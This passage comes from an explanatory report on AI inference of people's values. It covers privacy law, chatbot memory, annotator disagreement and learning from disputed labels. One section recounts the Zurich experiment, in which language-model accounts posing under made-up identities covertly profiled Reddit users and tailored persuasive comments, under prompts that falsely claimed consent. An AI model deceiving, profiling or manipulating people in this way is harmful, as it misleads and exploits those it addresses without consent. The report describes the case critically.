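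California's Consumer Privacy Act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or attitudes. That wording covers a value ranking much more directly than anything in Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2022 the state's attorney general issued an opinion that consumers are entitled to see such inferences on request, even when the business drew them from public information.

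But the business generally doesn't have to ask an adult's permission before making the inference. Consumers can tell it to stop selling their data and can limit its use of sensitive information, which includes religious and philosophical beliefs but not political opinions. The law also applies only to certain businesses, so a Californian city could rank its residents' values without breaching it. In California, Amber would therefore have a clearer right to see her ranking if a large company had made it, but a weaker right to prevent the ranking.

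### What chatbots remember

Values are inferred more often in chatbot conversations than in public consultations, because people ask chatbots for advice on careers, families and moral problems. Several chatbots now keep information from one conversation to the next. The companies present this as a convenience, and their controls mainly let users turn memory on or off and delete stored information.

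In 2025, OpenAI described ChatGPT's memory as having two parts. "Saved memories" were short notes that users could read and delete one at a time. A second setting let the system draw on all past conversations, and users could turn it off but could not see a full list of what it had drawn from them. When OpenAI extended this second setting to free accounts in June 2025, people in Europe had to turn it on, while people elsewhere who already had memory enabled received the same feature automatically.

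When Anthropic added memory to Claude later that year, it let users see and edit a written summary of what Claude had remembered. Google turned on a similar feature in Gemini by default in August 2025 and let users turn it off. All three companies also offered temporary or incognito chats that are not added to memory.

A user who tells ChatGPT that she is a vegetarian can find that note and delete it. But if the system infers from fifty conversations that she puts family before ambition, that inference may influence its advice without appearing in any list of notes. In May 2025, the developer Simon Willison prompted ChatGPT to print the profile it had compiled from his past chats, and it contained general descriptions of his interests and habits that he had never asked it to save. An editable summary is better than a list of notes, but only if it includes everything the system uses.

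None of these controls includes a separate permission for inferring values. In van Schaik and Renaud's interviews, one participant wanted to "selectively choose" which data to share, and a memory switch allows this only crudely. A user might be happy for a chatbot to remember her dietary needs but not want it to infer her moral priorities, and a single switch covers both. People can also provide information about their values directly. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* by Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tailors a model's answers to value profiles that people supplied by filling in a questionnaire.

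### The experiment on r/changemyview

In an experiment on how persuasive AI can be, researchers at the University of Zurich inferred people's personal traits without asking them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used accounts run by language models to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it.

For some of these comments, a second model first read the posting history of the user the comment was meant to persuade. It guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, and the first model used this profile to tailor its argument. The instructions to the second model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Some of the accounts also used made-up identities, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

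The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after they finished collecting data, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding.

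The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise and block publication. The university issued the lead researcher a formal warning, but initially said that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems are. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands against the university. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly.

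Most of the anger was about deception, so the case doesn't clearly show how people feel about inference alone. But the inference raised the study's clearest problem under EU law, because Article 9 covers political orientation without the doubts that apply to value rankings. The GDPR also applies to organisations outside the EU, such as a Swiss university, when they monitor the behaviour of people inside it. A court might have had to decide whether analysing Reddit users' histories counts as monitoring and whether a research exception applied.

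The profiles also seem to have added little. In the researchers' draft, about 18% of comments tailored to the person's profile earned a delta, compared with about 17% of comments written without one. A study without the profiling would have reached much the same conclusion about persuasion.

### Research on public posts

Researchers who analyse old posts without contacting anyone face far fewer objections. Review boards in the United States generally treat such work as exempt or outside their remit, because their rules cover research that involves interacting with people or obtaining identifiable private information, and analysing public posts involves neither.

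Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied r/changemyview, the forum used in the Zurich experiment. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, they asked whether people are easier to persuade when the other person shares their values. They took an existing collection of discussions from January 2013 to May 2015 and kept 10,181 posts on social, moral and political subjects, involving 23,095 users. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, rated comments on the 19 values in a later version of Schwartz's theory, marking each value as strongly expressed, weakly expressed, opposed or absent.

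For 704 commenters, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh also averaged each person's ratings across several discussions to estimate which values that person usually expresses. They describe these averages only as what someone tends to express, and avoid calling them the person's real values. Commenters were somewhat more likely to earn a delta from people whose values were already close to theirs. The odds were about 8% lower for each additional standard deviation of distance.

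In the standard ethics checklist at the end of the paper, the researchers answered "NA" (not applicable) to the questions of whether and how people had consented to the use of their data, and whether the data contain personally identifiable information. They explained that the dataset is public and anonymised, that they recruited no participants, and that their review board deemed the study exempt. They also released no profiles of individual users.

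This is ordinary practice, and the risk to any one user is small because nobody contacted the users and the results describe the group. But the answer on consent leaves out the step that creates new information. The users' posts were public, but there was no public record of how much each person cared about conformity or power until a model rated them. Elsewhere in the paper, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh recognise this problem for future systems, warning that people may find inferred values inaccurate, reductive or intrusive.

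The claim of anonymity is also weak, because a search engine can often match the text of a post to its author's username. Usernames are pseudonyms, and the treatment of pseudonymous data in European law is still unsettled. The Council's position would add an Article 25a on when such data count as personal. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that this follows a recent court ruling, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. Researchers who hold years of someone's posts may well be able to identify them, since people mention their jobs, towns and families.

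Users may not expect this kind of research even where it is legal. The best-known evidence is Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes's survey of Twitter users, "*Participant*" *Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Few respondents had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without permission. Their answers also depended on details such as the study's topic and whether it would quote them.

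The survey is old and asked about researchers using tweets, not about programs that profile their authors. It probably understates how much value inference would surprise people, who have even less reason to expect it. But people tend to object to a practice more in a survey than when it affects them. A more informative study would show r/changemyview users the value profile a model had drawn from their own posts, then ask whether the researchers should have needed permission.

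## Why do people disagree about which value a text expresses?

Two annotators can disagree about a value label because they define the value differently, they see different motives behind the text, only one of them sees any value in it, or one of them has made a mistake. Any of these disagreements can arise over one sentence in Amber's comment on nursing homes: "He's old enough to decide if a visit is worth the risk." The annotator in the earlier example took it to express autonomy.

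People may disagree about which value a text expresses because they define a value such as "autonomy" differently. The two Delft groups who read the Dutch COVID-19 comments both listed autonomy, but Liscio's appendix shows that their definitions differed. One group defined it as determining for yourself what you do and are allowed to do. The other included taking responsibility for your actions. Amber's sentence easily fits the first definition. An annotator using the second might object that a visitor can infect a whole nursing home, and that Amber's father cannot take responsibility for that. Tzeng and Dignum warn that people and cultures may interpret the same value differently. Organisers can reduce this disagreement by giving every annotator the same written definition.

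Annotators who share a definition can still disagree if they see different motives. Amber may believe that people should run their own lives, including in old age, in which case the value behind her sentence is autonomy. Or she may mainly want to end her father's loneliness and have picked the argument most likely to get him visitors, in which case the value is mental health. Her sentence fits both motives, and only more information about Amber could show which one she had.

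Another annotator might see no value in the sentence, reading it as a plain statement that her father is mentally fit to make decisions. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) treats whether a value is present as a separate question. For each sentence in its corpus of news articles and political manifestos, it records whether the sentence expresses any of 19 values and which ones.

Finally, someone reading quickly might notice "old" and "risk", assume that Amber is worried about infection, and choose "safety and health". That is a misreading, because she is arguing for the visit.

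Mistakes are hard to separate from real differences of interpretation. In the Delft experiment on context-specific values, 115 crowd workers completed the task, and the researchers kept the 72 who passed enough attention checks. Workers could fail one of the two checks in the labelling part and still be included, because even those questions left some room for interpretation. The workers also read machine translations of Dutch comments, so the text itself may have contained some errors.

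### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually measure disagreement by having several people label the same texts separately. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which they agree, but this is misleading for values because most texts don't express most values. Suppose two annotators read 100 arguments and each marks "security" on 10 of them, but they have only 5 of those arguments in common. They agree on 90% of the arguments, mostly because there are 85 that neither of them marked.

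| | Second annotator marks security | Second annotator does not |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator marks security | 5 | 5 |
| First annotator does not | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 arguments, mostly because neither of them marked security. If each had picked 10 arguments at random, they would both have marked security 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10) and both have left it out 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.90). Chance alone would therefore produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the annotators covered:

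kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative number means less than that. If one of the annotators had never marked security, the two would still have agreed on 90% of the arguments, but kappa would be 0. Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to larger groups of annotators. Researchers commonly call values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

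Kappa also depends on how common a value is. If both annotators had marked security on 50 arguments and still agreed on 90 of the 100, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. A low kappa for a rare value may therefore reflect its rarity as well as annotators' confusion about it.

### How much annotators agree

Joe Hoover and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, one of the best-known older collections, in 2020. It contains 35,108 tweets on seven subjects, including the Black Lives Matter movement and Hurricane Sandy. At least three annotators labelled each tweet with any of ten moral values, which come in opposed pairs such as care and harm, or as "nonmoral". The official label is the one a majority chose, and a tweet without a majority label counts as nonmoral.

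This rule hides some of the disagreement. If three annotators each see a different value in a tweet, such as fairness, loyalty and authority, the corpus records that it expresses no moral value. Liscio's work with the corpus gives some idea of how often annotators disagreed. They had been unanimous on only 37% to 43% of the labels that a trained model predicted correctly, depending on how he trained the model. In most of the model's errors, at least one annotator had chosen the same label as the model.

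Johannes Kiesel and colleagues collected arguments on controversial subjects and had crowd workers label them with 54 values based largely on Schwartz's. One argument in the extended collection was that a multi-party political system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One annotator labelled it as universalism and another as achievement and personal security. Annotators had to choose between one and five values per argument, so they could not record that an argument expressed none.

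Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, measured agreement on the eight most frequent values in this collection among the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. Agreement was substantial for dependability, moderate for caring, personal security and resources (wealth and possessions), and only fair for achievement, societal security and concern for all people. They suggest that people disagree more about achievement because it is tied to personal goals, whereas universalism rests on widely shared principles. However, concern for all people is part of universalism, and agreement on it was also only fair. It was the rarest of the eight values, which may have lowered its agreement score (kappa), so these figures are weak evidence for or against the explanation.

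Agreement between raters varies widely across datasets from 2025 and 2026. *Whose Values?* (2025) asked people to rate how strongly social media posts expressed each of 19 values. The average rank correlation between raters was 0.20, where 1 means two raters put the values in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Comparing each rater with the average of the others raised the correlation only to 0.26.

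The same study found that for 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, how much raters held the value themselves helped predict whether they would see it in a post. The researchers suggest that people project their values onto what they read. Alternatively, people who care about security may have a broader idea of what counts as security, in which case a common definition might reduce disagreement.

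Readers seem to agree much more about a text's subject than about the values behind it. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) had annotators label the justifications people gave in a survey. Agreement was high for topics but relatively low for values, sentiment, emotion and argument structure.

Agreement is higher in some of the newest work. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two annotators labelled each of 1,000 short Russian texts with the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values. They chose the same value 62.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.58. This is a better result than the 90% agreement in the security example, because two people choosing at random among ten values would agree only about 10% of the time. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators marked which values were present in 240 texts and reached a kappa of 0.81.

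These figures don't show that annotators have become better at recognising values. GPT-4o wrote the 240 texts, and a language model probably expresses values more explicitly than someone explaining a vote in one line. Two language models had already agreed on a label for each Russian text before any person saw it. The social media posts are probably closer to Amber's comments, and agreement on those was poor.

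### Do context-specific values help?

If people disagree partly because Schwartz's values are so abstract, they should agree more about values defined for the decision at hand. The Delft researchers tested this with the lists they had made using the Axies method. Each of the 72 crowd workers labelled some of 100 comments about COVID-19 measures or 100 about energy policy, using either an Axies list or Schwartz's ten values. Three workers labelled each comment using an Axies list, and three others labelled it using Schwartz's values.

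Agreement was significantly higher with the context-specific Axies lists than with Schwartz's values for both subjects. Averaging the kappas that Liscio reports for individual values gives 0.18 for the COVID-19 list, against 0.06 for Schwartz's values on the same comments. For energy policy, the averages are 0.19 and about 0.10. Even with the Axies lists, agreement was still poor on average.

The averages also hide large differences between values. These are the figures for the nine values used to label Amber's comments.

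| Value | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Economic security | 0.63 |
| Mental health | 0.51 |
| Acceptance of misbehaviour | 0.39 |
| Safety and health | 0.23 |
| Pleasure | 0.22 |
| Belonging to a group | 0.16 |
| Equality | 0.08 |
| Autonomy | 0.01 |
| Conformity | −0.02 |

This casts doubt on Amber's ranking. Whether safety and health comes first for her depends on whether her third justification expresses that value or conformity, and the workers agreed about conformity no more than chance would predict. Their agreement was no higher for autonomy, the label for her sentence about her father.

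The values at the top of the table are also the most like topics. Economic security has keywords such as "money", "shops" and "jobs", so an annotator could recognise it by noticing that a comment is about businesses. The best-scoring energy value, also at 0.63, was landscape preservation. Autonomy and conformity, by contrast, can come up in a comment about anything. Context-specific values may therefore have an advantage partly because some of them name a comment's topic, which people agree on anyway. These values would still be useful to officials, but their advantage would not show that annotators had become better at identifying motives.

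Workers also applied Schwartz's values less often than the Axies values, and Liscio notes that agreement is hard to assess for rarely marked values. This could explain some of the gap between the lists.

### Checking a label is easier than choosing one

The agreement figures above are far lower than some accuracy figures that AI companies report. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used Anthropic's Claude models to find the values expressed in 308,210 conversations between Claude and its users. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8% of the time.

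This high figure is probably due in part to how the system handled users' own values. To protect privacy, it recorded only values that users stated explicitly, which excluded many of the hardest cases, such as Amber's sentence about her father, where the value is only implied. In the paper's example, a user choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion says that the event should strengthen family bonds. The system would record "family bonds" as a value but not "economic inclusivity", although the user also mentioned the difference in cost. It found no user values in 54.9% of the conversations.

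The reviewers also had an easier task than annotators do, because they judged whether a given label fitted instead of choosing one. Several labels can fit the same text. For example, "safety and health" and "conformity" both fit Amber's third justification, and a reasonable reviewer would probably accept either. Two systems could therefore label every such comment differently, and give Amber different rankings, yet both score 100%. A reviewer who checks labels one at a time may also not notice a value that the system has missed.

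*Labels have Human Values* (2026) relies on a similar test. Ten psychologists marked 3,000 machine-made value labels as correct or wrong. Each checked a different tenth of the labels, so the test could not measure how often two psychologists would agree.

For the Russian texts, agreement between people and the language models depends heavily on how it is counted. Two people independently chose a value for each text. At least one of them chose the same value as the models for 95.0% of the texts, but both did for only 61.1%. The 95.0% figure is closer to what a reviewer's approval measures, which is whether a label is defensible, while the 61.1% figure is a better guide to whether another careful reader would have chosen that label.

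A high approval rate is still useful, because it rules out labels that make no sense. It may be enough for describing broad patterns across hundreds of thousands of conversations, as long as the system doesn't consistently choose one defensible label over another. Ranking one person's values requires stronger evidence, because a single debatable label can change which value comes first.

### Should the writer's own label count for more?

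The collections described above contain only readers' labels, so they can show how well readers agree, but not whether any reader is right about the writer. All the annotators could agree that Amber's sentence about her father expresses autonomy even if she was thinking of his loneliness.

Researchers have compared writers with readers more directly for emotions. *Can Third-Parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li et al., 2025) compared the emotions writers reported for their own texts with the labels outsiders gave those texts. Neither human readers nor language models identified the writers' emotions reliably, although the models generally did better. This suggests that agreement among readers is a poor substitute for asking the writer. But the result may not fully apply to values, because people usually know when they are angry and may be much less sure what they value.

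Whether Amber's label should outrank a reader's depends on what they disagree about. If they disagree about what motivated her, her label should normally prevail, because value inference is meant to find out what matters to her and she has much better evidence of that. She knows her father, what he has told her about the past nine weeks, and whether she would make the same argument for a stranger. She could still be wrong, because she may prefer a flattering motive or not have thought about her motives until someone asked. Her other votes and comments could give a reader good reason to doubt her label.

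A writer's knowledge of her own motive doesn't give her a better understanding of what the words on a list of values mean. Suppose she labels her sentence "conformity", taking the word to mean doing one's duty to one's parents. The Delft list defines it as complying with the authorities' rules and guidelines. Her account of her motive may be accurate, but her label would mislead anyone using that definition. It would be better to show her the definitions before she chooses a label, and to record her explanation as well as the label.

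Readers' labels are the right ones to use for judging how a text comes across. A moderator who wants to know whether a comment will sound like an attack on people's freedom needs to know how others read it, whatever its writer meant.

### Does disagreement show that values are subjective?

Papers on value labelling often call the task "subjective", and some connect this to a claim in moral philosophy. Homayounirad and colleagues say that disagreement about labels is natural because of "the subjective nature of valuing", and cite the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Mackie argued that there are no objective values, meaning that nothing is good or right independently of what people care about.

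Mackie's claim is about ethics. It bears on whether autonomy really is worth caring about, while the annotators want to know whether Amber cares about it and whether her sentence shows it. A priest and an atheist disagree about whether God exists, but they can agree that a diary expresses religious devotion. If they did disagree about the diary, settling whether God exists would not help them.

Annotators might therefore disagree about Amber's sentence even if values were objective, because they would still have to work out what she meant. And if Mackie is right that values are not objective, it can still be true or false that she wants her father to make his own decisions. Her motives may be too mixed for any single label to be correct, but that would not settle whether values are objective.

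Confusing the two claims causes a practical problem. If labels were subjective in the sense that no label could be wrong, there would be no reason to check them or to ask Amber what she meant. But an annotator who reads "He's old enough to decide" as a plea to keep visitors away has misunderstood the sentence, whatever is true about ethics. Homayounirad and colleagues don't claim that no label can be wrong, and they acknowledge that annotators can also differ because of noise in the labelling process.

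## How can a system learn from labels that people dispute?

Researchers usually settle disputed labels by majority vote and train the model on the winning label. Perspectivism is the practice of training and testing models on all the annotators' labels instead. It developed mainly in research on irony, hate speech and other subjects where readers often disagree, and few studies have applied it to values.

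Suppose five annotators read the comment "Let each shop decide about masks". Three mark it as expressing freedom and two do not. A majority vote records "freedom", just as it would if all five had agreed. The problem is worse when the same annotators are repeatedly outvoted. For example, if the two dissenters apply "freedom" only to individuals, not businesses, the other three can outvote them on every comment of this kind, and the model will learn only the broader reading.

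### Training on the distribution of labels

A model that labels texts gives each value a probability. During training, a formula assigns a cost to each prediction, and the software adjusts the model to lower the total. The most common formula is cross-entropy. If q is the share of annotators who marked freedom and p is the probability the model gives it, then

cost = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

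A majority vote sets q to 1, while the annotators' actual distribution sets it to 0.6.

| Model's prediction for "freedom" | Cost with the majority label | Cost with the 60/40 distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

With the majority label, 0.9 is a much better prediction than 0.6, and 0.99 would be better still, so training pushes the model towards certainty. A prediction of 0.6 gives the lowest possible loss when the target is the distribution of labels. Predicting 0.9 then gives a loss of 0.98, mostly from the two annotators who didn't see freedom, because the model gave their answer a probability of only 0.1.

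A model can learn the distribution of annotators' answers without a new algorithm. If it trains on each annotator's answer as a separate example, the average loss across those answers equals the loss against their distribution. This requires the individual answers, which many datasets lack. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the major public datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers either use one annotator per example or publish only a consensus.

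Cross-entropy is less suitable for testing a model than for training it. Even the ideal prediction of 0.6 has a cross-entropy of 0.67 here, whereas an ideal prediction for a unanimous comment has a cross-entropy of 0, so a model looks worse on a test with more disputes. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement that dropped cross-entropy for scoring. For yes-or-no labels, the competition adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. A prediction of 0.6 then scores a perfect 0, and a prediction of 0.9 scores 0.6, because it is off by 0.3 on each of the two answers.

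Five annotators also give only a rough estimate of how people in general would read a comment. If just 40% of all possible annotators would see freedom in it, a random five would still produce a majority for freedom about 32% of the time. A soft label (researchers' term for a distribution used this way) is more informative than a majority vote, but it can be just as wrong about the wider population.

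### Modelling each annotator

A 60/40 split among annotators doesn't show who the 40% are. To keep that information, a model can predict each annotator's answer separately. Researchers can train one model per annotator, which needs the most computing power, or they can use a shared model and either give each annotator their own output layer or input the annotator's ID number along with the text.

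Predicting each annotator's labels seems to help even when only the overall distribution of labels matters. In the LeWiDi competition, 15 teams worked on four datasets about sarcasm, irony, paraphrases, and whether one statement follows from another. The three best systems all predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined the predictions into a distribution.

How well this works depends heavily on the data. The irony dataset had 506 annotators, and the best system got 28.9% of their individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent answer. In the paraphrase dataset, the same four people rated all 500 items and explained their ratings. The best system's average error was 8% of the rating scale, compared with 36% for always guessing the most frequent rating. A public consultation resembles the irony dataset more closely, since it would probably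 have many annotators who each label a few comments.

*Taking a SEAT* tried to predict which values particular people see in a text. Five computer science students annotated 50 justifications from a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. They labeled the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (the "SEAT" of the title) of each justification, along with its values. Their agreement on values was barely above chance (kappa 0.01). The study then used Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict each student's value labels.

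The study measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that the model finds). A perfect score is 1. The model averaged 0.217 without any information about the student. It did better for every student when its input also included that student's annotations of the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of the same justification and several similar ones. The best score for each student ranged from 0.298 to 0.444. Adding only one of the four kinds of annotation did not improve the score on average.

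These scores are low, and they are probably somewhat inflated because each is the best of 20 set-ups tried on the same 50 texts. The highest is for the student who knew most about value theory, whose labels may have been more consistent. The method also saves little work, because the person must first annotate each text's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic, and could mark its values at the same time.

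*Taking a SEAT* did not test a simpler approach, which is to show the model a person's earlier value labels. The LeWiDi results suggest this might work, since the winning team made large gains by showing a language model how an annotator had labelled other items in the same task.

### Predicting which texts people will dispute

A system that can predict when annotators will disagree about a comment may not need to predict how each of them will read it. It could request more labels for that comment, or prompt a moderator to ask the writer what she meant. Homayounirad and colleagues tested two ways of predicting disagreement on arguments that four annotators had labelled for eight values. They called an argument subjective for a value if at least one of the four disagreed with the others.

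The indirect method predicted each annotator's labels and flagged an argument when the predictions differed. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 depending on the model, worse than the 0.51 from random guessing. The best version found only 40% of the disputed cases. The direct method trained a model to predict only whether annotators would disagree, and scored between 0.65 and 0.80. Llama 3.1 scored highest.

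The gap is probably smaller than it looks. For the direct method, the researchers balanced the data by adding paraphrases of disputed or undisputed arguments, whichever were rarer. They could not do this for the indirect method, because an argument carries labels for several values at once. The random guesses had a precision of about 0.5 for every value, as expected if half the test cases were disputed. But annotators disputed some values much more than others, so the guesses may also have been scored on balanced data. If so, 0.51 is an unfair benchmark for the indirect method.

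Even so, the direct method seems good enough to help decide which comments to review again. In Amber's consultation, it might flag her remark about people catching the virus on purpose, but it could not explain why readers disagree about the remark. The indirect method could in principle explain this by showing which annotators chose which value, which is why Homayounirad and colleagues think it is worth improving.

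### Calibrating predictions to values

If people's values explain why they judge a text differently, a model could use those values to predict their judgements. *Labels have Human Values* proposes a way to do this that focuses on calibration. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But a model can be calibrated across all raters and still be wrong about each group of them. Suppose that half of raters care most about free expression and call a chatbot's replies unsafe 20% of the time, while the other half care most about preventing harm and do so 80% of the time. A model that always predicts a 50% chance of an "unsafe" rating would be calibrated overall, but its prediction would be off by 30 percentage points for each group.

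The method sorts judgements into groups that reflect similar values, either by clustering the reasons raters gave or by matching those reasons to Schwartz's ten values. If no reasons are available, it uses the raters' demographics instead. When it groups by reasons, one person's judgements can fall into different groups, so the method doesn't assign anyone a fixed set of values. The model learns a separate vector for each group and adds it to its representation of the text. Training minimises cross-entropy plus a penalty that grows as the average prediction for a group moves away from that group's actual labels.

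On all six datasets, this method predicted labels better than a model trained on majority labels. One dataset contains 990 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 60 people. On that dataset, the method had an AUC of 0.76 and the majority-trained model 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of cases scores 1. The method's calibration slope was 1.02, against 0.74 for the majority-trained model. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means overconfidence. Removing the penalty reduced the AUC only to 0.74 but reduced the slope to 0.82, so the penalty mainly improves calibration.

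These tests are only indirect evidence for value labelling, because they measured whether values help to predict judgements about safety, duties and similar matters, not whether a system can identify which value a text expresses. Where the data included written reasons, the system chose the value group using the reason given for the same judgement it had to predict. A real system would have to get that information from the user.

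### Is the disagreement just carelessness?

An annotator who clicks at random also adds to the spread of labels, and a model trained on the full spread will learn from those clicks as if they were opinions. A majority vote filters out most random clicks.

Some evidence suggests that carelessness is not the main cause of disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites a study of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than 25% of those disagreements. Error could explain a larger share of disagreements about value labels, which are harder to assign. The Delft researchers had to exclude more than a third of their crowd workers for inattention.

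Researchers can also try to remove the careless answers and keep the rest. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that assumes each group of annotators has its own correct label for each item. Any answer that differs from the label of the annotator's group counts as "spam". By comparing many answers, the model estimates the groups' labels and how reliable each annotator is.

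The model was tested on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. It recovered most of the minority's labels even when the two groups often disagreed, while older methods got more of them wrong as disagreement grew. Its estimates of the annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true figures, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one correct label for everyone. When spam rose from none to 25%, accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average.

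The simulation favoured the model because the simulated annotators had one correct label per group. In real data, an annotator with good reasons for reading a comment differently from the rest of her group would look like a spammer. The model therefore protects minorities that the researchers identified beforehand, but not individuals with unusual views.

Asking annotators for their reasons can help distinguish unusual but sensible readings from random clicks. For one of the LeWiDi datasets, four annotators explained their labels, then judged whether each explanation was valid. Someone who had clicked at random probably couldn't give a valid explanation. This method takes a lot of work, though, as the 500 items produced 1,933 explanations and 7,732 judgements of them.

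### Can demographic groups stand in for individuals?

A system that predicts labels from age, gender or nationality can also be applied to people who have never labelled anything. But it risks the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what holds for a group on average also holds for its members. Even if older people mark "security" more often than younger people, a particular 70-year-old may not.

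*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) found that adding annotators' sociodemographic attributes to a model of individual annotators did not significantly improve its predictions of how they labeled toxic comments. In the LeWiDi competition, the winning team likewise found that demographics made almost no difference once the model had seen an annotator's earlier labels. However, another team improved its system by adding annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

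*Labels have Human Values* reports that, in the chatbot safety data, dividing raters by gender removed 2% of the disagreement about an average conversation, while dividing them by gender, ethnicity, age, location and education together removed 51%. Much of the 51% may come from dividing people into such small groups rather than from demographic differences. The five attributes allow 120 combinations, but only 60 people rated each conversation, so many combinations must have contained a single rater, which left no disagreement within the group.

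A better test from the same paper compares demographic groups with random ones. Without the calibration penalty, the model scored 0.74 with demographic groups and 0.68 with random groups. Demographics therefore carry some information about how people judge safety, but they are a poor substitute for information about the person. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how they label, clustering those who tend to agree.

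### Does the majority still win, and is it the right majority?

Keeping the distribution of annotators' labels doesn't help the minority if the system later picks the most likely label. Suppose that for each of 100 comments, 60% of annotators say it is about freedom and 40% say it isn't. A perfectly trained model predicts 0.6 for each comment. A program that applies the label to everything above 0.5 counts 100 comments about freedom, as a majority vote would. If the program adds up the probabilities instead, it counts 60. Designers therefore have to preserve the disagreement in training and at every later step.

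Adding up probabilities has limits too. It gives the minority reading a weight of 40% in the total, but doesn't clearly assign any comment to either reading. That is probably fine for a report on what thousands of residents care about. But it is odd to give freedom 0.6 of a point in Amber's own ranking, because the 60/40 split only measures how readers differ, and she may have meant freedom entirely or not at all.

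The annotators may also differ from the people whose comments they label. The four in Homayounirad and colleagues' study all had a Western background, and the researchers had no control over whether the annotators' views matched those of people in a real deliberation. They recommend retraining the system on labels from annotators who represent the participants. This makes sense for a town consultation, where residents could label some of one another's comments.

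If that is impossible, the operator could give more weight to annotators from groups that are underrepresented among the annotators. Suppose the three who saw freedom in the comment about masks were all under 30, the other two were older, and only a quarter of the town's adults are under 30. Weighting by age would turn a 60% majority for freedom into a 25% minority. But this lets two people speak for every older resident, which is the ecological fallacy again, so weighting makes sense only with many more annotators.

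It is also unclear how well any of these models would work for new people. The LeWiDi competition tested models only on annotators who had also appeared in the training data, a limitation that Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. In a consultation, most residents would be new to the system.

### From what people value to what a system should do

Even if researchers solved all these problems, and a model could perfectly predict how every resident reads a comment and ranks their values, officials could not decide from the predictions alone whether to lift the mask rule. They might learn that 60% of residents put freedom above safety, but they would also need a moral premise, for example that the majority's ranking should prevail, or that nobody should face a serious risk for other people's convenience. The philosopher David Hume is famous for pointing out this gap between claims about what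 is and claims about what ought to be.

A public consultation is different because its whole purpose is to let residents' values guide policy. Officials who hold one already accept that they should respond to residents, which supplies the missing premise but doesn't show that none is needed. They still have to choose a rule for combining conflicting rankings, and that choice can change the result completely, as in the earlier example of five people. They also owe something to people who never commented, such as Amber's father.

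Predicting how people will label a post doesn't settle what to do about it, and this is most obvious when some of the labels reflect prejudice. Ivey and colleagues cite research which found that conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A model that predicts every annotator well will reproduce this difference. A moderator can use the model to see who is likely to object to a post, but still has to decide whether to remove it. The moderator could follow the average annotator or give more weight to the people the post insults, and either policy is a moral choice. A technique called jury learning makes this choice explicit. *Beyond Majority Voting* describes it as selecting a juror from each representative group, so someone has to decide which groups are on the jury.

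*Labels have Human Values* leaves this decision outside the model. The user can specify a value perspective and get the judgement that the system predicts for it, or the system can present the judgements for several common perspectives. Presenting several works well for a chatbot, but not when a single decision is needed, such as whether a town should lift its mask rule. Someone also has to choose which perspectives to include. The paper suggests using those that appear frequently in the training data, which would leave out a value that few annotators hold, however good their reasons for it.

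## Who decides when a person rejects the values inferred for them?

Suppose the system tells Amber that her top value is safety and health, and she replies that it is autonomy. Four kinds of evidence bear on who is right: how she voted, the reasons she gave, how she would answer a values questionnaire, and what a model infers from everything she has written. These often conflict, so a system needs a rule for which takes priority.

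### Choices against justifications

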